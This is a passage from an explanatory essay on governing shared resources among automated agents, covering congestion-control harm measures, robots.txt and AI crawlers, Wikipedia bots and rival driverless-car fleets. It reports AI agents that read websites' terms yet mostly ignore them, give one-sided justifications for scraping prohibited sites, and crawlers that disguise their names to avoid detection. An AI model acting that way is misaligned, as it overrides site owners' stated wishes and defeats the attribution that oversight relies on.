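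Under the proposal, a new method may do no more harm to existing traffic than existing traffic does to itself. Suppose Alice's call would have dropped to 7.5 megabits, a harm of 0.5, if the file transfer had used the same method as the call. A new method that leaves her 10 megabits passes, but one that leaves her 5 fails because it does a harm of 0.67.

The result depends on which cases the tester compares. If a new method may do as much harm as the existing one does in its worst case, it can routinely cause harm that the existing method causes only very rarely. If it has to match the existing method case by case, it inherits old inequalities. For instance, where large transfers take 75% of a link they share with small ones, a small transfer using the new method could never take more than 25%. Ware and colleagues preferred a symmetric rule, under which a newcomer may harm an existing transfer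 as much as that transfer would harm, or be harmed by, an old-style transfer in the newcomer's place.

The IETF has since begun asking whether a new congestion control method could do more harm than the approved ones, including through delays and lost packets, but it has set no threshold for that harm. The question appears in its March 2025 guidance, *Specifying New Congestion Control Algorithms*, by Duke and Fairhurst, which also notes that CUBIC and BBR both spread widely before any approval. The test therefore binds only companies that want the IETF's endorsement.

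In 2026, Ware and colleagues adjusted the measure so that 0 means existing transfers lose only what they would lose under an equal split. In one setting where five CUBIC transfers competed with one BBR transfer, the harm fell from 0.68 with the first version of BBR to 0.09 with the third. The harm hardly changed on fast connections over long distances. The third version also did little to help a long CUBIC transfer recover after a burst of short BBR transfers. Testing only the first setting would have made the problem look solved, so the researchers also built a program that searches for the settings in which a method does the most harm.

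The same measure could work for AI agents. Suppose an assistant on the booking service gets an answer in two seconds when it searches alone and in four when a typical assistant is also searching, which is a harm of 0.5. A new assistant that raised the wait to ten seconds would score 0.8 and fail, because it does more harm than the typical one. The operator could measure this without knowing the new assistant's goals or how it works.

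But the rule protects existing behaviour even when that behaviour is bad. If today's assistants poll excessively, the rule allows tomorrow's to do the same. The amount of harm it permits could also grow over time, because it limits only the harm a new method does to the old one. A method that does little harm to older traffic but a lot to traffic of its own kind would pass. Once that method became the usual one, the next new method could do just as much harm.

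### Websites that ask crawlers to hold back

Websites control their own servers, but for decades most relied on requests to limit what automated visitors did. Since 1994, a site has been able to publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that particular programs may visit and how long they should wait between visits. The IETF published the format as a standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. The file itself blocks nothing, and according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), it isn't legally binding.

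Search engines had good reason to respect these requests because they needed sites to stay open to their crawlers (programs that download pages automatically), and sites wanted the visitors that search engines sent them. AI has weakened this exchange. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center study in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary only 1% of the time. Crawlers also put load on sites, and Willis and colleagues mention that AI crawlers competing for training data accidentally took some small code-hosting sites offline. Most of this harm falls on sites, which cannot retaliate by crawling the crawler.

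Kim and colleagues studied traffic to 36 websites at Duke University in February and March 2025. On one busy site, they posted three increasingly strict versions of robots.txt for two weeks each. Automated visitors complied less as the rules became stricter, which suggests that many follow the rules mainly when the rules barely restrict them. Tools that help companies improve their search rankings complied best, and ordinary search crawlers were among the worst. AI assistants and crawlers that gather training data fell in between. Crawlers for AI search rarely checked the file.

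These results come from one university, and other studies disagree. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt. A program chooses the name it gives to a website, and Kim and colleagues found signs that some visitors used the names of well-behaved crawlers to avoid detection. A site that blamed the named company would then punish the wrong one.

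### Assistants that visit for a user

Unlike typical crawlers, the assistants on the booking service each visit the site on behalf of one person. Such visits grew more than fifteenfold during 2025 on the network of Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, a site's robots.txt file does not stop such visits from OpenAI and xAI.

OpenAI says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" when a person starts the request. Anthropic says that its programs respect the file even then, and xAI's documentation doesn't cover these cases. OpenAI's argument has some merit, since nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page, but an assistant passes the page to software instead of showing it to a person. The argument is also weaker for an assistant that checks for a cheap seat every second all night, because it makes thousands of requests in response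 to one from the user.

An agent may read a website's rules and still break them. *ScrapeBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents follow websites' rules when asked to collect data. One GPT-based agent always opened robots.txt and opened the terms of service 82.8% of the time, but complied only 14.2% of the time. When agents explained why they had collected data from sites that explicitly prohibited it, about 70% of their explanations relied on the permission in robots.txt and disregarded the terms of service. A strong legal warning made most of the agents stop checking either document.

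Websites could reduce this confusion by stating their wishes more precisely. Robots.txt was designed to control access, and has no standard way to allow a page in search results but forbid its use in training. Cloudflare has added a line called Content-Signal, which states separate preferences for search, AI answers and AI training. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) reports that Cloudflare planned to include this line in the robots.txt files it manages for customers. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) concerns similar files for agents that act on websites. These formats still work only if the visiting software complies with them.

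Other sites have stopped asking crawlers to stay away and now set puzzles for visitors or trap crawlers in endless fake pages. One large network now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements if the site is new to the network, according to *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026). But blocking agents by name mostly affects those that identify themselves, which gives developers a reason to hide their agents' identities.

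Some publishers charge for access, but their prices may be hard to set because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reuse fetched pages across accounts. A publisher that charges per fetch may be paid once for a page that many users read. Reuse also reduces the load on the site, so a rule against it would protect the publisher's income but bring back some of the traffic.

Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had used its data without permission. A retailer later won a preliminary injunction against a shopping agent that worked inside customers' accounts, but a federal appeals court vacated it in August 2026. The shopping agent dispute centred on the developer's decision not to announce that an AI agent was active. Until courts settle such cases, an agent's owner can reasonably claim to be following its customer's wishes while the site's owner claims that the agent is trespassing.

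### Wikipedia's editing bots

Volunteers run thousands of bots that correct links, remove vandalism and do other routine work on Wikipedia. The bots have different owners, and any bot can undo another's edits. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) examined ten years of these reversals. On the English Wikipedia, each bot reversed other bots' edits 105 times on average, whereas each person reversed other people's edits 3 times on average. Some pairs of bots kept reversing each other for years.

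Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, looked at what the edits were for and concluded that most of the reversals were routine maintenance. Suppose editors rename the article "Car" to "Automobile", and a bot updates the links that point to it. A year later, the editors change the name back, and a second bot restores the old links. The second bot has reversed the first one's edits, but both did what their owners wanted. Geiger and Halfaker also found some real conflicts, but these were a small part of the total.

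The rebuttal is convincing because it explains the same records in more detail. The problem it identifies could also affect studies of AI agents that count deleted files or cancelled jobs, since these counts measure conflict only if someone checks whether the owner still wanted the lost work.

Wikipedia's rules probably help keep real conflicts between bots rare. On the English Wikipedia, a bot's owner must describe the task publicly and get approval from a group of experienced editors, usually after a trial. The bot edits from its own labelled account, and its owner has to answer complaints. Administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. These rules resemble those of the successful commons Ostrom studied, where membership was clear and the monitors answered to the users. But the bots' owners mostly want a better encyclopedia and are not commercial rivals, so the case is weaker evidence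 about owners who profit from each other's losses.

### Driverless cars from rival companies

Since 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis have shared streets with Tesla's in Austin and with Zoox's in San Francisco. The companies compete for passengers, but traffic law applies to all of them, and each loses if its car is in a collision. The law prevents harm less reliably when a violation mainly endangers someone else. In late 2025, Austin's school district reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses stopped for children around twenty times. Federal regulators investigated, and Waymo recalled its software in December to correct the fault.

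Much of driving depends on unwritten rules, such as how large a gap to leave or when a driver may merge. In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-technology company Mobileye tried to write some of these down as formulas, which they called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. The formulas express five principles:

- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Treat right of way as something others give, not something to take.
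- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first principle, the minimum gap between two cars is

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the car in front might brake as hard as B. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), ρ is half a second, a is 2, b is 4 and B is 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be about 40 metres.

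If every road user followed the formulas and the assumptions held, the kinds of collision that the formulas cover would not happen. The formulas also make it easier to assign blame, because an investigator can calculate which car left too small a gap. But the required gap depends heavily on the assumed values. If the company behind assumes that its cars will always brake at 6 instead of 4, the gap falls to 22 metres. Its cars can then fit more easily into traffic, while other drivers cut into the larger gaps that a cautious company leaves. Rivals therefore have a reason to choose optimistic values, much as the travellers had a reason to choose a low penalty for side effects.

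IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, sets out which assumptions about other road users a safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It doesn't specify values for these assumptions, so two companies' cars can both comply and still drive quite differently.

A company can change both sides of an encounter between its own vehicles. When Waymo's cars kept honking at each other in a San Francisco car park in 2024, Waymo updated their software. Rival companies have to adjust separately or reach an agreement. In December 2024, a Waymo car and a Serve Robotics delivery robot collided at low speed in the Los Angeles area. A person was controlling the robot remotely, so the collision was only partly between automated systems.

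In the United States, companies must report many crashes involving their automated vehicles, so a serious collision between two fleets should appear in the reports of both. The reports leave out encounters in which one car gives way. Researchers would need recordings from both fleets, or from cameras at busy junctions, to find out whether one company's cars routinely yield to another's, as the main-road cars often did to side-road cars in the Tartu simulation.

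### What the rules had behind them

The table compares the four cases on three conditions that matter in theory.

| | Can others identify an offender? | Do the same parties keep meeting? | Who wrote the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Rarely for a single computer, but researchers can test large websites | Large companies do, most individual computers don't | Programmers first, then a standards body |
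| Websites | Only if the visitor gives its true name | Large AI companies return constantly, but anonymous crawlers can change names | Engineers wrote the format, and each site fills in its own rules |
| Wikipedia | Yes, through the bot's account | Yes, often for years | The community of editors |
| Roads | Usually, through number plates and recordings | Yes, where fleets share a city | Governments, with companies filling in the details |

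Attribution and repeated contact helped, but they were not enough. OpenAI says openly that its user-directed visits might not follow robots.txt, and it returns to the same sites every day. Google was equally easy to identify when BBR took too much bandwidth from CUBIC, and it revised BBR. One difference is that Google wanted the IETF's approval, which depended on the people who complained, and had its own problems to fix. A small website has little that a large AI company wants. It may do better by acting through a network such as Cloudflare, which can block a visitor from many sites at once.

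In these cases, people designed nearly all of the rules that protected others, rather than programs working them out among themselves. Jacobson and Karels wrote the method for slowing down, engineers wrote robots.txt, editors wrote the bot policy, and governments wrote traffic law. The behavior that emerged from owners' separate choices was less considerate. Some browsers opened extra connections, some crawlers used false names, and websites settled into a mixture of CUBIC and BBR because neither method always gave them better performance.

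A designed rule can still spread without an authority to enforce it. TCP's congestion control reached millions of computers because it was the default in software that their owners already wanted. A few companies supply the models behind most LLM agents, so they could likewise spread defaults that limit harm to others. But these defaults would be easier to override, because a traveller can simply ask an assistant to poll more often, whereas changing how TCP behaves took a skilled programmer.
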